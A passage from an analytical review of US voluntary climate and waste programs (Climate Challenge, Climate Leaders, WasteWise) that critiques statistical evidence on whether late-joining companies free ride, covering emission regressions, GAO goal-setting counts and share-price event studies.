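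The evidence about late joiners is much weaker than that conclusion suggests. The confidence interval for their emission rates is consistent with rates a third lower than those of non-members, and also with rates nearly twice as high. A 10 percent cut would be a very good result for a voluntary program, but it amounts to 0.069 tons, and an estimate had to reach 0.437 tons, or 63 percent of the national average, to be statistically significant. With only 21 late joiners, the study could not have distinguished a 10 percent cut from no cut, so its finding of no significant difference does not show whether these companies reduced their emission rates.

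Comparing early and late joiners with each other is a better test of the theory. Their coefficients differ by 0.68 tons. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for this difference would run from about 0.12 to 1.24 tons, which excludes zero. They are probably not independent, since both come from the same first-stage model, and the researchers do not report a direct test of the difference. Still, the difference is better evidence that the two groups differed than the late joiners' own result is.

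The three coefficients also fit poorly with Delmas and Montes-Sancho's suggestion that the program as a whole looks ineffective because late joiners cancelled out early joiners' gains. The sample has 62 early joiners and 21 late joiners. Weighted by those numbers, the two groups' coefficients average about −0.31, while the estimate for all members is −0.055. To bring the average to −0.055, late joiners would have needed emission rates about 1.2 tons higher than those of comparable non-members, a gap larger than a typical coal plant's entire emission rate. The two regressions use different first-stage models, so an exact match isn't possible, but the mismatch suggests that the large result for early joiners depends on how the researchers set up the model.

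### Where 14.1 percent comes from

Delmas and Montes-Sancho report that early joiners achieved "a relative decrease of 14.1 percent," compared with 1.6 percent for all members. As an example, they give a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 and would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early, with the other variables held constant. That is a fall of 70 percent, much larger than the 14.1 percent the example is meant to illustrate.

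They do not explain how they got from one figure to the other, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. The example subtracts the early joiners' coefficient from the starting rate (0.69 − 0.486 = 0.204). The fall is 0.486 / 0.69, or 70.4 percent, and dividing by the five years from 1996 to 2000 gives 14.1 percent a year. The same steps for all members give 0.055 / 0.69, or 8.0 percent, and then 1.6 percent a year. An earlier working paper by Delmas and Montes-Sancho supports this reading, because it describes the equivalent figures as percentages "per year."

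| Version and group | Coefficient | Starting rate | Total fall | Divided by five | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, early joiners | −0.486 | 0.69 | 70.4% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Published, all members | −0.055 | 0.69 | 8.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Working paper, early joiners | −0.252 | 0.67 | 37.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% per year |
| Working paper, all members | −0.086 | 0.67 | 12.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% per year |

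The published version leaves out "per year," so a reader would naturally take 14.1 percent as the total fall over the program. That total is believable, but a fall of 14.1 percent per year implies a total of 70 percent, which is not.

Even as an annual figure, 14.1 percent is slightly off. A rate falling 14.1 percent a year for five years would end at 0.32 tons, not 0.204, because each year's cut would apply to a smaller amount. There are also only four years between 1996 and 2000.

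The percentage also depends on the starting rate. The sample's average was 0.93 tons, higher than the industry's 0.69, because these companies relied more on fossil fuel than the industry as a whole. Starting from 0.93 tons, the same coefficient is a fall of 52 percent.

A more basic problem is that the regression estimates the level of the emission rate in each year rather than its fall, even though the title of the results table refers to "changes." The equation keeps the gap between early joiners and non-members constant as the program goes on, so the estimated gap of 0.486 tons applies equally to 1996 and 2000. By this model, a typical non-member emitted 0.69 tons in 1996, while an otherwise identical early joiner emitted 0.204. Few utilities could have cut their emission rate that much within two years of a signing ceremony.

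### Whether a 70 percent fall is credible

Average emission rates for each fuel, which NRDC took from the Department of Energy, provide a physical check. In 1999, coal plants emitted 2,095 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (about 1.05 tons), oil plants 1,969 (0.98) and gas plants 1,321 (0.66). The example holds the share of power from fossil fuel constant, so the utility can reach 0.204 tons only by burning its fuel more efficiently or switching to a cleaner one, not by building reactors or wind farms. Replacing every coal plant with an average gas plant would have cut emissions by 37 percent. The newest gas plants emitted less than the average one, but no large utility replaced its whole fleet in five years.

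The industry's totals also suggest that early joiners did not cut their emissions from 0.69 tons to 0.204. NRDC reports that carbon dioxide emissions from power generation rose 20.3 percent from 1990 to 1999, while emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by less than 2 percent. Members generated about 60 percent of the country's power, and most of them joined early, so suppose that early joiners generated half of it. If they made that cut while the national average stayed at 0.69 tons, everyone else must have gone up to about 1.18 tons, which is more than they would have emitted by burning only coal.

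The utilities reported reductions of 136 million tons to the government for 1999, about 5 percent of the industry's emissions. About 70 percent of those reductions came from nuclear plants, in many cases because the plants were running for more of the year, as nuclear plants were across the industry. Even if every reported ton had been real and due to the program, the total would be a small fraction of the reduction implied by the regression.

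Research on similar programs also makes a large effect unlikely. Morgenstern and colleagues studied manufacturers that joined Climate Wise or reported to the federal emissions registry that Climate Challenge members also used. They estimate that either program changed spending on fuel and electricity by no more than 10 percent, and probably by less than 5. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, a summary of this work from the research institute Resources for the Future, warns against counting on very dramatic effects. Energy spending at a factory isn't the same as emissions at a utility, but the effect sizes are so different that this hardly matters.

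The regression's estimate for early joiners was large partly because a small estimate could hardly have been statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.180, the estimate had to exceed 0.353 tons, or 51 percent of the national average, to pass the usual significance test. If the true effect were a 5 percent cut, any estimate that passed would overstate it at least tenfold. This problem affects any small, noisy study, even when the researchers do everything properly.

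The data also show signs of problems. The emission rate in the sample averages 0.93 tons with a standard deviation of 0.66. Because emission rates cannot be negative, a spread that wide requires some rates above 1.4 tons, a third more than the average coal plant emits. In the working paper, the average company's rate rises by 0.07 tons a year, or about 10 percent of the national average, while the industry's rate was nearly flat.

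The cause may be a mismatch between data sources. Delmas and Montes-Sancho divided emissions from an EPA database by power generation from a Department of Energy form, and utilities were buying and selling plants throughout the period. If a sale appeared in one source before the other, the company's calculated emission rate would jump even if its plants' actual rates had not changed. Such errors would mostly add noise and increase the standard errors. They would bias the comparison only if they were more common in one group of companies than another.

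Plant sales can also change a company's real emission rate without helping the climate. Niagara Mohawk, one of the few members that promised to hold its emissions at 1990 levels, reported a large reduction for 1999, which it attributed to New York's restructuring of the industry, under which it had to sell its plants. A utility that sells its coal plants and keeps its reactors will have a much lower emission rate, but the coal plants will go on running under a new owner. The regression accounts for mergers and the number of plants but not for plant sales.

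### Whether early joiners were already cleaner

Even if the 0.486-ton gap is partly real, the program may not have caused it. The emissions data begin in 1996, after the early joiners had signed, and the regression does not include companies' emissions before 1995. An early joiner that had relied on efficient gas plants since the 1980s would therefore make joining early look as effective as one that cut its emissions after signing.

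The two researchers' best answer is that they used predicted probabilities of joining to correct for self-selection. But the correction requires that some of the traits that predict joining are related to emissions only through joining. The first stage uses nine traits that the second stage leaves out, including state politicians' environmental votes, regulatory expenses, trade association membership and the number of subsidiaries. If any of these is related to emissions in another way, the estimated effect of joining will wrongly include that relationship.

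The politicians' votes are the most doubtful of the nine. In the study's data, companies in states with greener politicians got less of their power from fossil fuel (a correlation of −0.34). The second stage controls for the fossil share but doesn't distinguish coal from gas. If companies in those states also burned more gas and less coal, they would have had lower emission rates whether or not they joined. They would also have had higher predicted chances of joining early, so the estimated effect of the program would include that difference. Greener states may also have had stricter air pollution rules, which can push companies toward cleaner fuels.

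Productive efficiency has a similar problem, because a company that gets more power out of the same spending may also burn less fuel per megawatt-hour, with or without a voluntary program. The working paper calls the first-stage traits "instruments," the usual term for variables that affect an outcome only through the thing under study. Neither version reports a test of whether the traits meet that condition.

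Delmas and Montes-Sancho tested a related assumption, that each company's unexplained component is unrelated to its chance of joining. They used the Hausman test, which compares the random-effects estimates with estimates based only on changes within each company over time. A large difference would suggest that lasting differences between companies were distorting the results. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.44), which favors their choice of model. But the test is a weak safeguard, because most of the traits that predict joining barely change in five years. The within-company estimates, which the study does not report, were therefore probably very imprecise, and that makes a significant difference hard to detect.

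Delmas and Montes-Sancho's working paper provides a stronger reply because it measures the change in a company's emission rate from one year to the next, so a company doesn't score better just for having always been clean. They found the same pattern. Across 633 yearly records, the coefficient was −0.252 for early joiners (standard error 0.121) and +0.056 for late joiners (0.111). The 95% interval for early joiners, −0.489 to −0.015, narrowly excludes zero, while the interval for late joiners, −0.162 to +0.274, includes it.

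This makes it harder to dismiss the result as a difference that existed before the program. But early joiners' rates may already have been falling before 1995, and the working paper has no earlier data to check that either. The estimate is also too large to take literally. Because the outcome is an annual change, the coefficient of −0.252 means early joiners' rates fell a quarter of a ton more than non-members' every year. At that pace, a utility that started at 0.67 tons would reach zero in under three years, unless non-members' rates were rising steeply. The working paper avoids this result by subtracting the coefficient once and treating the answer as the change over the whole program.

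The two versions therefore agree on the direction of the effect but not its size, and neither estimate of the size is plausible. They also cover nearly the same companies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Repeated records are a smaller concern. The random-effects model allows for the fact that a company's records are related, so the second stage doesn't treat 638 records as 638 separate companies. It doesn't allow for companies with the same parent, which probably ran their plants according to one plan, so their records contain less separate information than the model assumes. The study also doesn't mention adjusting its standard errors for the use of estimated probabilities in the second stage. Correcting either problem would usually widen the intervals. The early joiners' result in the published version would remain significant with somewhat wider intervals, since its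 coefficient is 2.7 times its standard error. In the working paper the figure is 2.1, so a small adjustment could make the result insignificant.

### Whether the comparison was fair to late joiners

The study counts companies that signed at the end of 1995 together with those that joined in 1998, which seems odd but can't explain why late joiners did worse than early ones. If the 1995 signers were really early joiners that ran behind schedule, counting them as late joiners should have made the two groups look more alike. The true gap between the first signers and the last would then be larger than the study found.

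The 1997 and 1998 signers had a different disadvantage, because the data stop in 2000. They had two or three years to show results, while early joiners had more than five. If a late joiner ordered new equipment when it signed and the equipment began running in 2001, Delmas and Montes-Sancho would count the company as symbolic. However, the program's own deadline was 2000, and a company that joined in 1998 knew how little time it had. It is therefore fair to say that late joiners contributed less by the deadline, but not that they never meant to contribute.

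Late joiners may also have had less to cut, since they got less of their power from fossil fuel. A 10 percent cut in emissions from burning coal lowers the rate of an all-coal utility by about 0.1 tons per megawatt-hour, but that of a half-nuclear utility by only about 0.05. The second stage controls for the fossil share, but this adjusts only for a company's starting point and not for how much it could cut. Still, the difference in fossil share was modest, and it could explain why late joiners' cuts would look small but not why their estimate is slightly positive.

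The study controls for the fossil share of each utility's power, so it doesn't count cuts made by lowering that share, for example by running reactors more or adding renewable energy. This is one of the main ways for a utility to cut its emission rate, and companies named such measures in their Climate Challenge agreements. The study therefore leaves out much of what members had promised to do, which could have hidden real progress by early joiners, late joiners or both.

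The last possible source of unfairness in the comparison is spillover, meaning that the program also influenced non-members, or late joiners before they signed. Spillover probably did not hide a large effect, because non-members would have had to be improving too, and the industry's emissions per kilowatt-hour hardly changed in the 1990s.

The program could have helped even though the industry's emission rate stayed flat, if the rate would otherwise have risen. Heo and colleagues point out that deregulation pushed utilities to compete on price during the 1990s, which favored cheap coal. NRDC argued the opposite. It said that if every reduction utilities reported for 1999 had been real and due to the program, the rate would have risen by 3.5 percent over the decade without it, which NRDC thought unlikely. Neither estimates what would have happened without the program. Spillovers would have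 reduced the measured effect for both early and late joiners, so they do little to explain why the two groups differed.

### A plant-level evaluation

In a separate evaluation, a draft from May 2009, Heo and colleagues at Indiana University studied 358 power plants that belonged to investor-owned utilities. Companies that joined the program at some point owned 225 of them. The data run from 1990 to 2006, which covers the program, the five years before it and the six years after it.

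The longer period allowed them to use a fixed-effects model, which compares each plant with itself in other years. Anything about a plant that never changes, such as its location or original design, drops out of the comparison, so a plant that was already clean in 1990 can't make the program look effective. They also corrected for unexplained emissions that tend to carry over from one year to the next. They couldn't rule out that emissions at members' plants were changing differently from those at other plants for reasons unrelated to the program.

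During the program, the emission rate of members' plants fell by 44 pounds per megawatt-hour more than that of other plants (standard error 28). That is about 2 percent of the average member plant's rate and is not statistically significant. The 95 percent interval runs from a cut of about 99 pounds to an increase of 11, which rules out a cut much larger than 5 percent. From 2001 to 2006, the difference grew to 67 pounds, or about 3 percent, and became just significant.

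These numbers are far more plausible than those from the company-level study, and the two are hard to reconcile. Early joiners made up three quarters of the members in that study. If they had cut their rates by 70 percent, the rate at the average member's plants would have fallen by around half even if late joiners did nothing, but Heo and colleagues found a drop of 2 percent.

The plant-level study includes only plants that burn fossil fuel, so it misses any cuts a company made by running its nuclear reactors more. This omission can't explain why the two studies' results differ, though, because the company-level study also excludes most of those cuts by holding the fossil share constant.

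In the plant-level study, Heo and colleagues also examined how members lowered their emission rates. They split the rate into the carbon dioxide released per unit of heat, which falls when a plant switches to a cleaner fuel, and the heat needed per unit of electricity, which falls when a plant runs more efficiently. Members' plants released about 1 percent less carbon dioxide per unit of heat during the program and nearly 2 percent less afterwards, and both changes were significant. Their efficiency did not improve significantly. Many members' agreements included maintenance and efficiency projects at coal plants, so either those projects had little effect or non-members were doing the same things.

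In the same model, plants that had to meet federal limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain, had estimated carbon dioxide rates about 80 pounds lower than other plants. That difference was larger than the one associated with membership in the voluntary climate program.

Heo and colleagues also conclude that members' plants increased their total emissions both during and after the program. This finding deserves less weight than the others. Their model has one term for membership and another that varies with how much power the plant generates, and the estimated effect of membership is the sum of the two. For the average member plant, which generated a little under a million megawatt-hours a year, the first term adds about 17 percent and the second subtracts about 18 percent, so the sum is close to zero. After the program, the two terms cancel almost exactly. The increase applies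 only to small plants, and the model holds each plant's output constant, so it does not capture emissions that rose because the plant generated more power.

The plant-level results also bear on the first stage of the company-level study. Heo and colleagues found that plants in states with greener politicians were less likely to belong to members, while Delmas and Montes-Sancho found the opposite for companies. The samples differ, and a company that owns many plants counts many times in the plant-level study but once in the company-level study. Still, the reversal makes this relationship a shaky basis for the probabilities used in the second stage, which depend partly on it.

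Heo and colleagues suggest that investments made during the program may have taken years to reduce emissions, though they note that growing public concern about climate change or other voluntary programs could also explain the later drop. If the effect was delayed, a study that stops in 2000 is especially likely to miss late joiners' reductions. If a company signed in 1997 and took five years to lower its emissions, its pledge would look symbolic in such a study but successful in a longer one.

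Heo and colleagues did not compare early joiners with late ones, although they had the data to do so. The spreadsheet they obtained from the Department of Energy lists the date each utility signed.

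## 2002–2011: Climate Leaders, firms' entry dates and their progress

Climate Leaders was an EPA program for individual companies willing to set emissions targets. It required more of its members than Climate Challenge had. Federal auditors counted how many members had set a target, by the year they joined. The count covers targets and paperwork but not emissions, so it is only partial evidence of how late joiners compared with early ones.

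### What joining required

President George W. Bush announced Climate Leaders in February 2002 as part of a climate policy that relied on voluntary action. The main source on how members progressed is *Climate Change* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

A company joined Climate Leaders by faxing in a one-page agreement, and the EPA charged no fee. The company then had to prepare an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, write a plan for collecting and checking the data, negotiate a goal with the EPA, and report its emissions every year. The EPA expected the inventory within about a year of joining and the goal within about a year after that. It gave each company up to 80 hours of free technical help to get started.

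The goal had to cover at least all of a company's US operations, run for 5 to 10 years, and be markedly better than the emissions performance the EPA projected for the company's industry. These terms were stricter than those of Climate Challenge, where a utility could satisfy its agreement by promising a single project.

EPA staff also reviewed each member's inventory and visited at least one site per company, unless the company hired an outside verifier. They had made 25 visits by November 2005, and most of the errors they found were small, such as leaving out the propane that forklifts burned.

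In return, companies got publicity. *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program* (Futran 2011), a master's project at the University of Pennsylvania, lists press events, articles in trade publications and speaking slots at industry conferences. Members could use this recognition from the day they joined, long before they had a goal.

The program had no written policy for members that fell behind. EPA officials told GAO that they could telephone a slow company, send it a letter or remove it. By November 2005 they had removed no companies, though they planned to send letters to two. The officials thought that continuing to work with a company that was making an effort was better for the environment than expelling it.

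### Two kinds of goal

A company could promise to cut either its total emissions or its emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output). Of the 38 members with goals in November 2005, 19 had chosen total emissions, 18 had chosen intensity and one had chosen both.

Like the promises per kilowatt-hour in Climate Challenge, an intensity goal lets total emissions rise if output grows fast enough. If a company cuts its intensity by a fraction c while its output grows by a fraction g, its emissions change as follows:

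new emissions = old emissions × (1 − c) × (1 + g)

Emissions stay the same when g = c / (1 − c). The table applies this to some of the goals that GAO lists.

| Company | Promised cut | Period | Growth in output that would cancel the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinergy | 5% of total US emissions | 2000–2010 | None, because total emissions must fall |
| Holcim (US) | 12% per ton of cement | 2000–2008 | 14% |
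| Miller Brewing | 18% per barrel | 2001–2006 | 22% |
| Pfizer | 35% per dollar of revenue | 2000–2007 | 54% |

Pfizer's goal looks the most ambitious, but it is measured against revenue, which can rise when a company raises its prices. Of the 19 members with intensity goals, 15 avoided this problem by using physical output, such as barrels or tons.

Bush's own national target was to cut US emissions intensity, meaning emissions per dollar of economic output, by 18 percent from 2002 to 2012. Total emissions would still have grown by 13 percent under that plan. Government forecasters had expected intensity to fall by 14 percent without any new policy, and by 2006 they had raised that forecast to 17 percent.

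Intensity goals can still be useful. A cement maker that expands may be taking business from a dirtier rival. The EPA projected that four of the five members whose goals came due in 2005 would cut their total emissions as well. It also checked whether companies had met their goals by shrinking or outsourcing production.

The choice of starting year is more troubling. The EPA asked companies to use the most recent data they had, so that they could not take credit for cuts made before they joined. Yet 22 of the 38 goals started from 2000 or 2001, so any cuts those companies made before the program began in February 2002 counted toward goals it was supposed to have prompted.

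### Progress by year of entry

GAO gives exact numbers for the companies that joined in 2002 and 2003. Subtracting these from the program's totals gives the figures for later entrants.

| Year joined | Companies | With a goal by November 2005 | Share | Months since joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 35 | 22 | 63% | 35 to 45 |
| 2003 | 16 | 11 | 69% | 23 to 34 |
| 2004–2005 | 23 | 5 | 22% | 22 or fewer |
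| Total | 74 | 38 | 51% | |

Of the companies that joined in 2002, 63 percent had set goals, compared with 41 percent (16 of 39) of those that joined later. This gap does not necessarily mean that late joiners did less, because the EPA allowed about two years to set a goal and none of the 23 companies that joined in 2004 or 2005 had been members that long. Five of those 23 had set goals early.

Only the 2002 and 2003 entrants had had roughly the full two years. The 2003 entrants were slightly ahead despite having had a year less, but the difference is too small to mean much. With groups of 35 and 16, its 95 percent interval runs from about 22 points in favor of the 2002 entrants to 34 points in favor of the 2003 entrants.

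The first members were also at a disadvantage because the EPA didn't finish its reporting guidelines until April 2004, so a company that joined in early 2002 spent two years preparing its inventory under unfinished rules. An EPA official told GAO that companies completed their inventories an average of two years after joining, but only one year after the guidelines came out. In Climate Challenge, by contrast, the early joiners had helped to write the terms before they signed.

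Thirteen of the companies without goals had joined in 2002, so they had received the program's recognition for about three years or more without promising a specific cut. Nine of them were negotiating goals with the EPA and four had not begun. Some members that were slow to set goals had reasons that don't suggest bad faith. One was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit that would affect its emissions, and another was arguing with the agency over whether one type of emission belonged in its inventory. Still, if symbolic members were mostly late joiners, fewer of the companies that joined in the first year should have lacked goals.

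A fairer test would compare the share of each year's entrants that had set a goal within 24 months of joining. GAO's figures don't allow this because they don't include the dates on which companies set their goals. Even this test would measure only how quickly companies set goals. A member could set an easy goal on time and change nothing, or set one late after already cutting its emissions.

Membership kept growing faster than members set goals. Ilić and Mollet (2022), who studied how the stock market treated members, started from an EPA list of 264 companies in May 2009. Of these, 87 had set goals and another 19 had already achieved theirs, so the share with a goal had dropped to 40 percent, from 51 percent in 2005. Newer members may have been less committed, but a program that has recently taken in many companies will also have many that are not yet due to set a goal.

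### No comparison of early and late members' emissions

There appears to be no published study comparing the emissions of early and late Climate Leaders members. Futran's review mentions Delmas and Montes-Sancho's finding that late joiners of Climate Challenge were more likely to participate symbolically, but does not test it on Climate Leaders. Morgenstern and colleagues' research on Climate Wise and the federal emissions registry can't be used for this comparison either, because its census data end in 2001, according to the EPA.

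Such a study would be hard to do for most industries. Members began measuring their emissions when they joined or shortly before, so there is usually no record of their earlier emissions. Many non-members had no emissions inventory. Sixty of the 74 members in 2005 also belonged to at least one other EPA voluntary program, so a researcher who found a cut in emissions would have trouble telling which program caused it.

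Power companies are the exception, because the government tracked emissions from their plants whether or not they joined a voluntary program. American Electric Power, Cinergy, Exelon, FPL and PSEG all had Climate Leaders goals by 2005. A study like Heo and colleagues' plant-level work could compare such companies' plants before and after they joined, but there may be too few companies to separate early joiners from late ones.

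EPA's *Benefits of Partnership* estimated that the program as a whole would cut emissions by more than 11 million metric tons of carbon equivalent a year if members met their goals. Carbon equivalent is a unit that puts different greenhouse gases on one scale. The cut would equal about 0.6 percent of US emissions in 2002. The estimate is a forecast based on members' promises, and some members would have made part of those cuts anyway.

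### Whether investors rewarded membership

In the theory about symbolic members, joining brings legitimacy, so a company can profit from membership without doing the work. If that profit is large, investors should notice it, and the company's share price should rise when it announces that it has joined.

Two studies have looked for this. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, used an event study, a method that separates a company's own news from movements of the whole market. They first estimated how each share usually moved with the market over about 250 trading days. They then calculated:

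abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe the share's usual behavior. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, so the share usually moves a little more than the market. If the market rises by 0.5 percent, the share should rise by 0.6 percent. If the share instead falls by 0.4 percent, its abnormal return is −1.0 percent. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn added up the abnormal returns from the day before each announcement to the day after.

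The sample started with 181 companies that had joined Climate Leaders by 2008, 11 of which had since left. It was limited to companies with shares listed in the United States and an exact announcement date, and it excluded announcements that coincided with other important company news. For comparison, the study included companies that endorsed the principles of Ceres, a network of environmental and public interest groups. These principles are a general code of conduct with no specific emissions targets. The table excludes the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile.

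| Announcement | Number | Average abnormal return | Rises and falls | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Climate Leaders, all years | 58 | −1.00% | 19 and 39 | Yes |
| Joined in 2002–2005 | 22 | −0.73% | 8 and 14 | No |
| Joined in 2006–2008 | 36 | −1.17% | 11 and 25 | Yes |
| Set a Climate Leaders goal | 16 | −1.13% | 4 and 12 | Yes |
| Endorsed the Ceres principles | 19 | +0.45% | 12 and 7 | No |

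Share prices fell by about 1 percent when companies joined and by 1.1 percent when companies announced a goal. The companies in the two groups only partly overlap, so adding the two falls doesn't give a typical member's loss. The fall on joining averaged $3 billion, but some very large companies raised that average. The mean Climate Leaders company in the sample was worth $93 billion and the median $28 billion.

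Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn note that the fall was larger and more significant for companies that joined in 2006–2008. This is weak evidence that investors treated early and late joiners differently. A result can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two groups differing significantly, and the early group was smaller. When returns were measured over five days instead of three, the fall was larger for the early group (1.83 percent) than for the later one (1.28 percent). In their regressions, which accounted for company size, industry and other traits, joining in the later period made no significant difference.

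Excluding the autumn of 2008 also affects the comparison of early and late joiners. The average abnormal return across all announcements was −0.73 percent without that autumn and −0.20 percent, no longer significant, with it, so the average for the 16 excluded announcements must have been a gain of nearly 3 percent. All 16 came from Climate Leaders members, most of them among the last companies to join in the period studied. Prices swung so widely that autumn that the gain is probably noise, but it is another reason not to conclude that investors disliked late joiners more.

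Keele and DeHart (2011), in *Partners of USEPA Climate Leaders*, also used an event study. They found an average abnormal rise of 0.56 percent on the day of the announcement, which was not significant, but significantly negative returns over two of the three longer periods. Their results are therefore closer to Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's than the announcement-day figure suggests, and they too conclude that joining did not help share prices.

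These results are evidence against membership bringing companies large financial benefits, but they can't rule out small ones. The invented utilities Northfield and Southmoor each gained $4 million in legitimacy from signing, which would be about 0.01 percent of the value of a $28 billion company, far too little for an event study to detect. Share prices also reflect only what investors expect a company to earn, and a company can gain legitimacy even when its shareholders expect lower profits.

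The falls may even be a sign that investors did not see membership as symbolic. A company that signs a form and does nothing else spends almost nothing, so its value should hardly change. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn attribute the falls to investors expecting members to spend heavily on cutting emissions. The Ceres result fits this explanation, since a general code of conduct commits a company to less. However, 19 announcements are too few to be sure that the two programs differed.

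Another possibility is that investors took the announcements as a sign that managers were spending the company's money on their own causes. Share prices fell more at companies that gave shareholders fewer rights, and these companies were also more likely to join. If this worry about managers is why prices fell, the falls are weak evidence of whether companies went on to cut their emissions.

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also compared members with rivals in the same industries. Companies that joined had more environmental strengths on their record, such as pollution prevention programs, and had faced more shareholder resolutions about climate change. A simple comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would therefore probably have made the program look more effective than it was.

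Ilić and Mollet examined whether membership paid off when regulation came closer. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. Shares of Climate Leaders members showed no significant abnormal return, while shares of companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange, a private trading scheme with legally binding commitments, gained about 0.8 percent. The exchange worked much like the system in the bill, which may explain the difference. Still, the result provides no evidence that investors thought Climate Leaders had prepared its members for a climate law.

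Customers may have valued membership more than investors did. An anonymous interviewee told Futran that former members said the program had helped them win contracts and made their employees happier. The interviewee also supplied details of the program's staffing, so the account may be secondhand. The members Futran interviewed were mostly large, profitable companies that already prioritized the environment.

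### The Inspector General's review of other programs

In 2008 the EPA's internal watchdog published a critical review of 11 of the agency's voluntary climate programs, which dealt with emission sources such as landfills, coal mines and aluminum smelters. Climate Leaders was not among them, so the review is evidence of how the agency ran voluntary programs, but not of what Climate Leaders members did.

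The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008) put an upper limit on what these programs could achieve, using the agency's estimates of how much each industry could cut at a given cost. A voluntary program can be expected to produce mainly cuts that pay for themselves. Such cuts came to 19 percent of the emissions projected for 2010 in the industries with estimates, or 86 million of 448 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. If companies had been willing to pay $15 a ton, the figure would have been 43 percent.

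Reaching 19 percent would require every company to make every cut that pays for itself, so a real program would achieve less. The figure also leaves out carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, which makes up most US emissions. It is therefore a poor guide to Climate Leaders as a whole, although some members, such as chip makers and power companies, belonged to industries that the review covered. But the reasoning applies to any voluntary program whose members make only the cuts that pay for themselves.

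The review also found weak data in eight of the 11 programs. None of the written agreements it examined had consequences for failing to report. Only 12 percent of the members of WasteWise, a waste reduction program, reported their annual results, while all seven members of the aluminum program did. Managers told the reviewers that stricter terms would drive members away, and that they wanted to keep existing members and add more.

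Climate Leaders asked more of its members than these programs did, including site visits and negotiated goals. But it had the same weakness in dealing with companies that fell behind, and its officials gave GAO much the same reason. As in Climate Challenge, this weakness protected symbolic members whether they joined early or late.

### Mandatory reporting and the end of the program

The EPA told the Inspector General that it was drafting a rule to make greenhouse gas reporting mandatory, as Congress had directed in December 2007. The rule took effect on January 1, 2010, and required thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. The companies it covered no longer needed a voluntary program as a reason to measure.

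In September 2010 the EPA wrote to members that it would wind down Climate Leaders over the following year. According to Futran, the reasons in the letter included the new reporting rule and the growth of state and private programs that could do the same job. Mondaq's *The Climate Report* (2011) lists the Carbon Disclosure Project and The Climate Registry as programs members could move to. The EPA also planned a new recognition scheme with private organizations so that companies could still get public credit for their emissions cuts.

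Many members were angry. The letter arrived a month before their annual meeting, and some told Futran they had kept their plane tickets so they could "yell at EPA in person." Several people Futran interviewed thought the Obama administration wanted to look tougher on industry than its predecessor. The program never had more than about four full-time staff.

Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities covered by the mandatory rule cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the government published their data. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no such effect. Tomar attributes the cuts to managers comparing their plants with those of competitors. Climate Leaders may have lacked this effect because its members reported emissions for the whole corporation, which would have made such comparisons difficult.

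Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same reporting rule and found a more limited effect. Companies subject to it reduced their emissions per unit of output more than other companies did, but did not reduce their total emissions more. Nearly half of the Climate Leaders members with goals in 2005 had promised only to reduce emissions per unit of output.

The closure also makes it harder to compare early and late members. Of the 38 goals in place in November 2005, 34 had end dates of 2010 or earlier, while the program was still running. A company that joined in 2008 and took two years to set a goal would have chosen an end date of about 2012 or later, after the EPA had stopped collecting reports under the program. A count of goals met during the program would therefore favor early joiners, even if late joiners kept their promises just as well.

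## 1991–2026: the same question in other environmental programs

Few studies outside the utility industry were designed to test whether late joiners free ride. The main one is about WasteWise, an EPA program for reducing garbage. Evaluations of three other programs also include results by joining year, although the researchers were mostly interested in other questions.

### WasteWise: who sent in the annual form

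The EPA started WasteWise in 1994 for businesses and other organizations that wanted to cut their municipal solid waste, or ordinary garbage. Joining was free. Members set their own goals for preventing waste, recycling, and buying or making recycled products, and were expected to report their progress every year. They got free technical help, a chance at an award, and the right to advertise their membership whether or not they reported. Only about 150 members reported in 1999, and the EPA had not dropped anyone for failing to report.

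Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, counted a member as a free rider if it did not complete the annual form. Their explanation for late joiners differs from the one in the Climate Challenge study, which Delmas also co-wrote. When a program is new, members don't know whether the agency will enforce its rules, so they report to be safe. Later entrants can see that nothing happens to members that don't report. As the program grows, each non-reporter also becomes harder to notice.

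In December 1999 the two researchers sent a questionnaire to all 947 members, and 106 replied. They checked the answers against EPA records and found only one member that wrongly described itself as reporting. They then estimated each member's probability of reporting with a probit model, which is similar to the logit model in the Climate Challenge study. The table converts their results for joining year into probabilities, on the assumption that a member that joined in 1994 had a 60 percent chance of reporting, about the share of respondents that reported, and that the other members differed only in when they joined.

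| Joined in | Coefficient | Standard error | Chance of reporting | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0 (baseline) | | 60% (assumed) | |
| 1995 | −0.335 | 0.703 | 47% | 7% to 90% |
| 1996 | +0.988 | 0.813 | 89% | 36% to nearly 100% |
| 1997 | +0.042 | 0.567 | 62% | 21% to 92% |
| 1998 | −0.308 | 0.538 | 48% | 13% to 84% |
| 1999 | −2.030 | 0.883 | 4% | under 1% to 48% |

Delmas and Keller conclude that later entrants were more likely to free ride. But the table doesn't show a steady decline in reporting by entry year, and only the 1999 entrants differ significantly from the 1994 ones. The questionnaire went out on December 18, 1999, when those members had belonged for less than a year, and many of them may not have owed an annual report yet. If members stopped reporting because they learned that the EPA didn't enforce its rules, the 1998 entrants should have reported much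 less too, since the agency had never removed a member for failing to report.

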